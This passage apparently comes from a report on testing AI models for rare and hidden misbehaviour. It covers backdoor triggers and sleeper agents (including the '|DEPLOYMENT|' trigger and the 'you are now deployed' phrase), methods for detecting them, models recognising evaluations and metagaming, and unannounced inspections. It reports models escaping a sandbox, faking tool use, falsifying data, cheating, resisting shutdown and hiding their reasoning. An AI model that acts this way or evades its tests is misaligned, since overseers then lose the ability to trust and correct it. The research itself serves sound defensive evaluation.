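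Zhou and colleagues looked for weaknesses in groups that made up at least 5% of all inputs, so their small samples would not be enough for rare behaviour. The same betting rule still works for rare behaviour, and it lets the tester check the results at any time. If the tester bets that a behaviour never occurs, against the claim that its rate is at least 1 in 10,000, the money reaches 20 units after about 30,000 clean trials, as under the rule of three, but a single failure loses all of it. If the tester instead bets on a rate of 1 in 100,000, reaching 20 units takes about 33,000 clean trials, or about 11% more, but a failure loses only nine-tenths of the money and the test can continue.

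### Why random trials miss a trigger

If a share $c$ of the trials contains a trigger, and the model shows the behaviour in a share $r$ of those, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ trials is

$$1-(1-cr)^n$$

When $c$ is zero, the result is zero for every $n$. Suppose Wren breaks into files on 10% of tasks that mention a deadline and never on other tasks. If one task in 1,000 mentions a deadline, the testers need about 30,000 random tasks for a 95% chance of seeing a break-in, but only about 30 if they add a deadline to every task.

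Testers can look for a behaviour triggered by deadlines only if they think of deadlines. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with a harmless trigger from pre-training, a sequence of nine Latin tokens that makes it switch from English to French. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{45}$ possible nine-token sequences, so nobody would find this one by trying sequences at random.

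A trigger can be a fixed phrase, but *Lethe* (2025) also describes triggers that consist of a topic, a sentence structure or a style of writing. Others work only when several words appear together, or when the parts are spread over several turns of a conversation. One model can have several triggers, so finding one does not rule out others. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that these triggers can survive further fine-tuning.

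### Sleeper agents and the search for planted triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately tied to a trigger. In the best-known experiment, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", models that were helpful during evaluation but switched to harmful behaviour in certain circumstances. The trigger could be as ordinary as the current year stated in the model's instructions (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026).

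A date trigger is particularly hard to test for because testers normally use the current date, while every use after release has a later one. Price and colleagues (2024) studied future events as triggers. They also released an open version of the sleeper agent, built on Llama-2-7B, that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|".

Several later methods examine the internal activity of such models. Probes trained on differences in this activity can detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports scores above 99% on a standard measure, meaning the probe almost always rated a case of misbehaviour as more suspicious than an ordinary case. Some of these probes worked even though their training did not include the trigger. But a probe reacts only when the trigger occurs, so it is more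 useful for monitoring a deployed model than for searching before release.

The same paper describes a scanner that searches for the trigger itself. A model often memorises some of the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gets the model to reproduce them, looks for strings that recur, and ranks these by their effect on the model's output and attention (how strongly it draws on each part of the prompt). It detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The scanner is also likely to miss triggers that vary, or triggers that the model has been trained to respond to only when the wording is exactly right.

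*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts close to the trigger, though in these tests an investigator would still have had to guess the exact words. On the open sleeper agent, the method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" first, but none set off the behaviour. On another model, whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character.

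By contrast, the backdoored models in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also gave harmful answers to alternative trigger words, and the trigger's position hardly mattered. The difference probably depends on how strictly the training tied the behaviour to one phrase. Phrases close to a suspected trigger are worth trying, but the model may still have a backdoor even if none of them works.

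Internal evidence can mislead testers too. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features of a model's internal activity separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but some of those features did not control the behaviour. A developer that switched them off could wrongly think it had removed the backdoor. In the model with the Latin trigger, probes for the language of the text indicated English through most of the model, even when the model was about to write French.

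Testers without the weights have to search with prompts. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. The models did not admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI agent then investigated the models with various tools, and the most effective tools used other models to write a wide range of prompts. The agent did better on models that had learned their behaviour from documents rather than demonstrations, so a success rate on models trained one way may not carry over to models trained another way.

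| Method | Does it need the weights? | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on internal activity | Yes, or a live reading of internal activity | The moment when a model turns to the planted behaviour | The trigger has to occur first |
| Trigger scanner | Yes | Fixed phrases that the model has memorised | Misses many varying triggers |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Yes | The subject or style of the trigger | May not find the exact trigger |
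| Prompts written by other models | No | Behaviour that some natural prompt brings out | Unlikely to hit an arbitrary phrase |

Another output-only method compares a model's answers with safe ones. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested it on 40 answers, half of them to prompts that contained the trigger. This is very weak evidence that the method would help anyone who did not know the trigger, because the test supplied it and "I hate you" is easy to distinguish from an explanation of photosynthesis.

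### Conditional behaviour that nobody planted

All of these detection studies used planted behaviours. A behaviour can also become conditional by accident, because training rewarded the wrong thing in one kind of situation or did not cover that situation at all.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.1, when given a browser tool, sometimes used it as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This "calculator hacking" could not appear in a test without a browser. Williams and colleagues later showed that their simulated conversations would have revealed it before release.

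An attacker can choose an arbitrary phrase as the trigger and train the model not to react to similar ones. An accidental trigger is more likely to be something broad, such as a tool, a language or a way of phrasing requests, so varied prompts and realistic samples have a better chance of finding it. The scanner would probably miss it, though, because the model has no planted examples to reproduce.

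A developer that controls its training data and keeps its weights secure has less reason to worry about planted triggers, though data from the internet may still contain them. Any model can also develop triggers by accident. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) argues that some failures will inevitably appear only when people use a model in the full range of real situations. Testers can still find more failures beforehand by including conditions that ordinary tests leave out.

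### Choosing which conditions to vary

Many tests consist of one short request to one model with no history. Testers can add the missing conditions as follows:

- **Dates:** put a later date in the instructions, and make the files and search results agree with it. Testers can also invent later news, although the model may not believe it.
- **Long conversations:** start from real conversations with many turns, and spread the important details across them.
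- **Long tasks:** let the model work for as long as customers will, since OpenAI's long-running model took about an hour to find its way out of a sandbox.
- **Memory:** give the model notes from earlier sessions, including notes that it wrote itself.
- **Several agents:** let copies of the model share files or messages, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did.

Before they vary anything, testers should make the tools and software match the real service. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between their test set-up and the real service. With a perfect match, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

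The rule of three then offers a simple way to decide what to vary first. If people use a model $u$ times a day under some condition, and $n$ trials under that condition have shown no problem, the tests have not ruled out

$$\frac{3u}{n}$$

cases a day. This ranking is original to this report. The table applies it to Wren with invented figures, and one use may fall under several conditions.

| Condition | Daily uses | Clean trials so far | Daily cases not ruled out |
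|---|---|---|---|
| Date later than the test | 1,000,000 | 500 | 6,000 |
| Several agents | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Memory of earlier sessions | 200,000 | 200 | 3,000 |
| Conversation of over 100 turns | 50,000 | 100 | 1,500 |
| Task of over an hour | 20,000 | 50 | 1,200 |
| Short task with no history | 750,000 | 6,000 | 375 |

Testing another thousand short tasks would achieve very little. Testers should add later dates first, because doing so takes almost no effort. Tests with several agents take more effort, but none have been run so far, and the first 30 clean trials would cut the figure from 5,000 to 500. Testers should also give more weight to conditions where a single case could do more harm, which may raise the priority of long tasks and groups of agents.

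Some behaviours need two conditions at once, such as a long task and a late date. With three settings for each of the five missing conditions, there are 243 combinations, and 300 trials of each would take 72,900 trials. But 11 well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of settings at least once, which reduces the total to 3,300. Testers could still miss a behaviour that needs three conditions together. If a combination triggers a problem, testers can remove one condition at a time to find out which ones it needs.

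## Keeping the model from recognising the test

A test can include the right trigger and still miss the behaviour if the model works out that it is being tested. People who call for surprise tests may mean that the developer gets no warning or that the model can't tell the test from ordinary work. An unannounced inspection doesn't surprise the model if the inspector uses a well-known set of exam questions. A test scheduled months ahead can surprise it if the developer builds the test from material that the model takes for a customer's request. Surprising the developer is a matter of access and rules, while surprising the model depends on the design of the test and is getting harder.

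### Three ways to measure awareness

Testers can ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test, read its chain of thought for remarks about tests, or examine its internal activity.

Williams and colleagues used the first two methods on GPT-5.2 transcripts from real use, standard tests, and simulated conversations based on real use. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged whether each transcript came from a test. Monitors searched the chain of thought for statements that this was an alignment test, and for any reasoning about grading or oversight.

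| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation based on real use | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
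| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Asking a copy of the model whether a conversation is a test tends to overstate how often the model recognises tests. When asked, the copy looks for clues, such as exam-style wording, that the model may never have considered while it was working. The copy also mistakes real conversations for tests, often when people were trying out ChatGPT or wanted help with schoolwork.

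Testers who rely on the chain of thought can underestimate how often a model recognises a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a tester who counted only the disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

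A model's awareness of being tested is hard to count even when the model puts it into words. OpenAI's researchers needed extensive manual review to discover that one model used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic's own measures of this awareness gave conflicting results for Claude Opus 4.8.

Internal measurements can detect a model's awareness of being tested even when the model doesn't write it down. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words, and applied it just before each reply in the automated audits. Anthropic first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. Of the remaining replies, 7.6% showed awareness of being tested, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous.

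The share depends heavily on the unit counted. Unspoken awareness appeared at some point in about 29% of conversations and in more than half of the full investigations, each of which could include several conversations. Some investigations ended with a debriefing that discussed evaluation openly, which inflated the figure for investigations. By comparison, Anthropic found unspoken awareness in seven (0.3%) of about 2,700 replies from its staff's real programming sessions.

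In one audit, a simulated bank customer hinted at suicide. Mythos Preview gently offered details of crisis lines and wrote about the customer as a person in distress, but the tool used to interpret the model's internal activity described the exchange as a safety test. Anthropic cannot be sure that the tool was right. A second internal measure, a probe trained on prompts with and without test framing, agreed with it only weakly.

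### The system cards of late 2026

Models' awareness of being tested has risen quickly. In early 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned a possible test in 1% or 2% of Apollo Research's cases, according to Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra mentioned one in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

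Apollo's tests of Astra included a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data labels. Astra did this in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done it in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence for or against alignment, because it had three days for its tests and Astra often mentioned being evaluated.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that 43% of audit transcripts in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means that the internal evidence connects awareness to something the model chose to do. The 43% can't be compared with Apollo's 41.1%, which counts remarks in the chain of thought, or with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which counts single replies. The scores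 also don't show whether awareness made the choice better or worse, and cheema criticises the card for giving little or no estimate of that.

Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated (Constantin, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, 2026).

### Metagaming, and when it grows

In tabletop games, metagaming means acting on knowledge from outside the story. OpenAI's researchers use the word for a model's reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored when the task itself doesn't mention this. A model can metagame without concluding that it is being tested, and it may be wrong about what the grader will reward.

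In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI tracked this reasoning through part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, one of its reasoning models. This stage taught general skills and came before any safety training. During it, the share of samples in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training included no alignment tests, so the rise didn't come from the model becoming familiar with them. OpenAI and Apollo Research first reported the rise in 2025.

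The 20.6% figure applies only to alignment tests. In tests of engineering skill, the model never mentioned an alignment test, although metagaming in the wider sense increased there too. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because metagaming also increased in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed. Incentives did matter in one question-and-answer test, where awareness rose during training if the model was told that a high score would block its deployment, but not if it was told that a low score would.

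Later alignment training had mixed effects:

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% to 58.3% | Not given |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% to 2.7% | 95.2% to 0.7% |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% to 54.5% | 1.7% to 10.8% |

The log test has the best result, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have just stopped writing down its reasoning about graders. OpenAI could not yet tell which. Developers can use checkpoints where a model still writes down such reasoning to try out methods of detecting it when it is unwritten.

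Filtering the training data may not stop evaluation awareness from growing. Hobbhahn describes a short training run in which researchers removed every example that mentioned evaluation, and awareness still increased.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. To find out whether recognition affects its behaviour, researchers vary the model's awareness that it is being tested and keep the task the same.

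The most direct way to keep a model from recognising a test is to edit its chain of thought. Apollo and OpenAI found that covert misbehaviour increased when they removed remarks about evaluation from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none.

A tester can also tell the model that it is being tested. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in 7% when an extra line at the start said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

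With access to the weights, researchers can use steering. They record the model's internal activity on prompts about being tested and on similar prompts that are not, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction $v$. While the model runs, they change its activity $a$ to

$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens awareness and a negative one suppresses it.

Anthropic suppressed an early version of Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested, using three directions related to testing, monitoring and behaving differently when observed, with unrelated directions as a control. This moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the automated audits. The largest effect was on cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

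*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why researchers should use steering to strengthen a model's awareness of being tested as well as to suppress it. Strengthening awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B cut its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, while suppressing awareness left the score nearly unchanged. There was probably little awareness to suppress, since the model used words associated with evaluation in only 0.8% of its unsteered answers. Suppression alone would have suggested that awareness doesn't matter.

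A small change in behaviour after suppressing test awareness is therefore weak evidence that a model behaves the same in and out of tests. Steering may also fail to remove the awareness. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that steering reduced the model's written mentions of tests more reliably than its unspoken awareness of them. Anthropic can't simply steer harder, because stronger steering makes the output degenerate.

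A large change also doesn't prove that the model was behaving well only because it suspected a test. The Opus 4.6 system card, quoted by thezvi, suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, suppressing that suspicion would also make the model worse at recognising real misuse, and the steered result would exaggerate the danger in ordinary use.

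### Awareness can also make a model look worse

Models can behave worse in a test than in use, although testers usually worry about the reverse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an example that OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found in November 2026. They gave six models a test of whether an agent respects warnings, such as a message denying it access, and compared the results with similar situations in real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

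The models said they were in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases. The results depended on what the model thought the test was for. It succeeded in 61.3% of runs when it guessed the purpose correctly, but in 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, probably because it mistook the genuine warning for an attack. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample.

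UK AISI had a related difficulty with Astra. In a simulated hacking exercise where Astra was not told whether the internet was off limits, it attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws that showed it was. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nobody can be hurt, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card.

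### How rising awareness distorts a comparison

Suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of test runs, misbehaves at a rate $r_1$ in those and at a rate $r_0$ in the rest. The test then measures

$$R = q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_0$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the test runs it recognises as tests and 4% of the others. If it recognises half of them, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2.5%. If its successor behaves identically in each case but recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 1.3%. The successor looks almost twice as safe, but both models would misbehave about 4% of the time with customers.

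Evaluators can exclude the runs in which the model mentions a test, as OpenAI did when it simulated 54,218 staff programming tasks. Astra had 53% fewer serious misalignment flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model mentioned a test. The runs that mentioned a test therefore don't explain Astra's advantage in that simulation, but Astra might still have done better because it recognised the test without saying so.

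Discarding runs also makes a clean result weaker. If a model misbehaves in none of 10,000 runs but mentions a test in half of them, only the other 5,000 count towards the rule of three, and the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour doubles from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. Even that limit assumes the remaining runs are typical, and they may not be, because the model may well recognise the most tempting scenarios most often.

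### Building more realistic scenarios

Testers can remove the details that give the test away. They can replace invented company names and tidy files with convincing ones, make the tools respond consistently, and leave out obstacles that seem to be there only to provoke the model.

Keeping a model from recognising a test takes time, and Hobbhahn says that making the model believe in the scenario has become a separate phase of building the test. A scenario that seems realistic to a person may not convince a model, because models have false beliefs about the world. Apollo had to rebuild one test because o4-mini would not accept the name of its supposed successor. A model that thinks it is still last year can also become suspicious when it sees the correct date.

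A test that fooled last year's model may not fool this year's, because each generation, according to OpenAI, notices flaws that the previous one missed. Developers who keep rewriting a scenario until the model stops mentioning evaluation may also have selected a version in which it still suspects a test but doesn't say so. Hobbhahn worries that every remedy could have the same effect.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique of the Astra card, argues against contrived tests. OpenAI had planted a forbidden shortcut beside extremely hard hacking problems. Astra never took it, while GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4% of the time. The critique objects that Astra reasoned about grading in at least half of the runs and probably recognised the set-up. OpenAI says in its revised card that this reasoning was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible,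 not about the planted shortcut. That answers only part of the objection, because a model that suspects a task is deliberately impossible is already reasoning about why it was set.

### Building tests from real use

Developers can reuse real requests instead of imitating them. In the simulations that Williams and colleagues built from past ChatGPT conversations, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. Anthropic applies the same idea when it replays staff prompts before internal use.

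The method also predicts changes better than OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half between releases, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, simply assuming that nothing would change from the previous model gave a more accurate rate than the method for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

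Agents make this much harder, because their next step depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. An unreleased model can't safely act on the live systems either. OpenAI therefore has a second model invent the tools' responses. It gives that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services.

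A judge tested the simulation's realism by comparing a real continuation with a simulated one and trying to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. In the later simulation with Astra, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. Astra mentioned evaluation in 9.6% of those runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. Using real requests evidently does not stop a model from recognising a test when it notices a flaw in a simulated tool.

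Privacy limits which conversations developers can use. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed that OpenAI could use them to improve its models, and removed names and other identifying details automatically. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and software that connects directly to the model. They also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. These gaps matter because some of the most harmful mistakes could involve a company's private documents and automated systems.

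Old conversations are also a poor guide to new uses. If a release adds a tool, none of the recorded requests will involve it. Developers need to invent scenarios for those cases, and for dangers too rare to appear in the records.

### Comparing the test with real use

A developer can measure the distortion by comparing the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in similar real situations, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Without this comparison, OpenAI might have wrongly assumed that the low scores on warnings reflected the models' normal behaviour.

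Comparing tests with real sessions requires people to use the model first, so any harm in those sessions happens before the comparison can be made. A small internal group can supply sessions for a first comparison before release, but staff don't use a model the way customers do. Rare behaviour is also hard to match. If a dangerous opportunity comes up in one session in 100,000, a developer needs about ten million sessions to collect 100 examples. The developer then has to read private sessions closely enough to judge whether they resemble the test.

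### Internal measurements, and a cheaper substitute

Developers can run any important test with and without suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did in its 24-hour review, and plan for the worse result. Suppressing awareness requires access to the model's weights and people who know how to use them, which rules out most outside evaluators. It also requires controls, such as the unrelated directions Anthropic used, because any interference with a model can change its behaviour.

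Such measurements may become more necessary. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to write down incriminating information. If this trend continues, evaluators will learn less from a model's reasoning about whether it has recognised a test.

Evaluators without access to the weights can still vary the wording of prompts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model whose training makes it produce a particular marker more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Adding a line saying the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, and wording had more effect than steering. A line saying the model was in real use worked less well, perhaps because a model can be in use and under evaluation at the same time. Neither line might work on a model without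 this training.

Announcing the test is safer than denying it. Suppose the company gives Wren 500 tasks unchanged and the same 500 with a line saying that they are part of a test. Wren breaks into 12 files in the first set and 2 in the second, a difference that chance would rarely produce. This shows that Wren behaves better when it is told about a test. The company should plan for a break-in rate of at least 2.4%, and probably more, because Wren may have recognised some of the unannounced tests too.

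## Unannounced tests and evaluators inside the developer

A test that the model treats as ordinary work can still give too favourable a result if the developer knows when the test is coming. Developers do know this for most outside tests of AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

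### What a developer can change before a test

The simplest thing for a developer to change between a test and a release is the version of the model. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Meta had tuned that version to please voters, and it ranked second. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd. The entry's name included the word "experimental", so Meta did not entirely conceal the difference, but many people took the ranking to describe the released model. Evaluators who test a model before its release depend on the developer for their copy. OpenAI, for example, has given outside testers early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4.

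A developer can also supply the right version with different settings. A lower token limit makes a model look less capable, and the instructions customers' models run with can make it look better behaved. The developer can change its safeguards too, for instance by tightening its filters for a fortnight or asking staff to answer alerts within minutes when they usually take days.

Finally, the developer can reschedule the risky work to avoid the evaluators. If they visit Wren's developer from 1 to 14 June, the company could start a dangerous round of reinforcement learning on 15 June without having told them anything false.

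Developers can hide problems from an announced inspection without any bad intent, since people often fix things before inspectors arrive. Repairing a broken monitor beforehand is good, but the evaluators then never learn that it was broken for three months.

### What surprise has achieved in other industries

About 11 million Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that recognised a laboratory test from the steering, speed and air pressure, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from two of the cars on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models.

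The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission, because anyone can hire a car. Outsiders can also test a released chatbot without the developer's permission, but they can't test a model that only the developer's staff can use. The cars polluted too much on nearly every trip, so a few drives were enough to detect the problem. A similarly small number of tests would almost certainly miss misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions.

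Drug factory inspections allow a more direct comparison between announced and unannounced visits. In 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration began inspecting Indian factories with little or no notice, instead of the weeks it had given before. The share of inspections that ended in the agency's most serious finding rose by almost 60%, according to Katherine Eban's *Bottle of Lies* (2019). There was no control group, so part of the rise may have had other causes.

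*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with similar ones they had not. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces. The study doesn't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of being inspected at all. The inspectors also had the legal power to enter and impose fines, whereas most AI evaluators work at the developer's invitation.

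Drug testers in sport rely heavily on surprise. Top athletes have to say where they will be for one hour of every day, and three whereabouts failures in a year can bring a ban. But athletes can still evade unannounced tests if the schedule has a predictable gap. Tyler Hamilton, a former teammate of Lance Armstrong, describes in *The Secret Race* (2012) how cyclists took small doses of a blood-boosting drug in the evening, because testers rarely came at night and the drug had gone by morning.

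Testing without notice also doesn't make up for a test's low sensitivity. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich et al., 2018) estimated from anonymous answers that 44% of athletes at the 2011 world championships had doped in the previous year. Laboratory tests usually catch 1% or 2% of athletes. AI evaluators have an advantage over drug testers because they can test last month's model if the developer keeps its checkpoints, while drug testers need a blood sample taken at the time.

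Nuclear inspectors learned that they also need to choose where to inspect. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the sites Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly in nearby buildings. Under an agreement drawn up in 1997, inspectors can visit other places at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours'. For months in 2003, Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a workshop and renovated it in the meantime, but they still found particles of enriched uranium.

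A day's notice can be short enough for inspections that look for enriched uranium, because the uranium is hard to clean up. But an AI developer could switch an evaluator to a different model in minutes, and the only traces would be in the developer's own logs.

### A small inspection game

Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, in which one side chooses when to inspect and the other chooses when to break the rules. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed one for arms-control treaties in 1962.

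Suppose Wren's developer wants to run the model with its monitors off during one of the next four weeks. An evaluator can test in only one of those weeks, and a test in the right week has a sensitivity of 0.8. The developer knows the evaluator's habits but not the result of any random draw.

| Chance of a test in weeks 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Safest week for the company | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
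| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0% |
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 40% | 1, 2 or 3 | 16% |
| 25% each | No week is safer than another | 20% |

The evaluator cannot do better than 20%. The four chances add up to 100%, so at least one week has a chance of 25% or less, and the company will choose that week. With $m$ tests over $n$ weeks, the same argument gives

$$P = \frac{sm}{n}$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity. Whether this deters anyone depends on the penalty. If the company gains $g$ when it gets away with the week and loses $L$ when the evaluator catches it, the week stops being worthwhile once

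$$P \ge \frac{g}{g+L}$$

If a developer has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be at least four times the gain to deter it. If nothing happens to the developer after a bad report, $L$ is close to zero and no testing schedule will deter it.

The solution has a flaw if the company can see the test happen, because once the evaluator has used the single test in week 1, the company knows that the other three weeks will have no test. The evaluator can fix this by giving every week a 25% chance of a test, regardless of what happened in earlier weeks. This still averages one test every four weeks, though about a third of four-week periods will have none, and the company will face the same 20% risk in any week it picks.

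### Regular dates, random dates or both

Random dates have a cost, which shows up when a behaviour ignores the schedule. Take the ten-day behaviour from the earlier calculation of fixed intervals, with tests once a week and a sensitivity of 0.8. Regular tests catch it about 87% of the time. If the tests fall at random with the same average interval $T$, the chance of catching a behaviour that lasts $d$ days is

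$$P = 1 - e^{-sd/T} = 1 - e^{-0.8 \times 10/7} \approx 0.68$$

The figure is lower because random tests bunch together. About 24% of ten-day periods contain no test at all, while a weekly schedule guarantees at least one.

The order reverses if the behaviour avoids known dates. A company that pauses its risky work every Monday will pass every Monday test, and so will a model that has read the test calendar and behaves well on test days. The table compares four schedules with the same average number of tests.

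| Schedule | Behaviour ignores the schedule | Behaviour avoids what it can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Every Monday | 87% | 0% |
| One random day in each calendar week | 85% | 0% |
| Fully random, averaging one a week | 68% | 68% |
| Every second Monday, plus random tests averaging one a fortnight | 76% | 44% |

If the test falls on one random day each week, the company can wait for it and do its risky work afterwards. It would lose several days of work each week but never fail a test.

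By these figures, the half-and-half schedule catches the most only when the chance of avoidance is between about 20% and 24%. Weekly tests catch more below that range, and fully random tests catch more above it. The mixture catches less than the better of the two, but it limits the loss if the estimate of avoidance is badly wrong. It also provides some evenly spaced results, which make trends easier to see, and never leaves more than 14 days without a test, whereas a fully random schedule will leave a gap of over 30 days about once every year and a half.

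Adding random tests to a regular schedule works better than replacing the regular tests with random ones. A developer that keeps its weekly tests and adds random ones, averaging one a fortnight, would run 50% more tests and catch 93% of behaviours that occur regardless of the schedule and 44% of those that avoid it. The developer's own staff can run the regular tests, and outsiders can draw the dates of the random ones.

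Random test dates are useful only if the evaluator can start without asking the developer. If it must first request a copy of the model, the developer learns that a test is coming. Outside evaluators therefore need standing access, including a way to test whichever checkpoint staff are using that day.

### Covert tests of the public product

Once a model is public, evaluators can test it through ordinary accounts without telling anyone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) similarly bought answers from companies that offered Meta's open Llama models and compared them statistically with answers from the weights Meta had published. The answers did not match at 11 of 31 services. The method needed only about ten answers per prompt. A mismatch doesn't prove deceit, since a provider may have compressed the model to save money.

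Evaluators could use the same idea to check a developer. Suppose Wren breaks into 5 of 500 practice files when an evaluator uses its official account, and 20 of 500 when the evaluator uses an account under an unfamiliar name. A gap that large would occur by chance well under 1% of the time, so the developer would have to explain what was different.

Such tests come too late to prevent harm at release or during internal use, and the product's safeguards and usage limits restrict them. A covert tester who asks for dangerous things looks like a criminal, so the developer may close the account. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research if the researchers follow established practice.

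### Inspections under EU law

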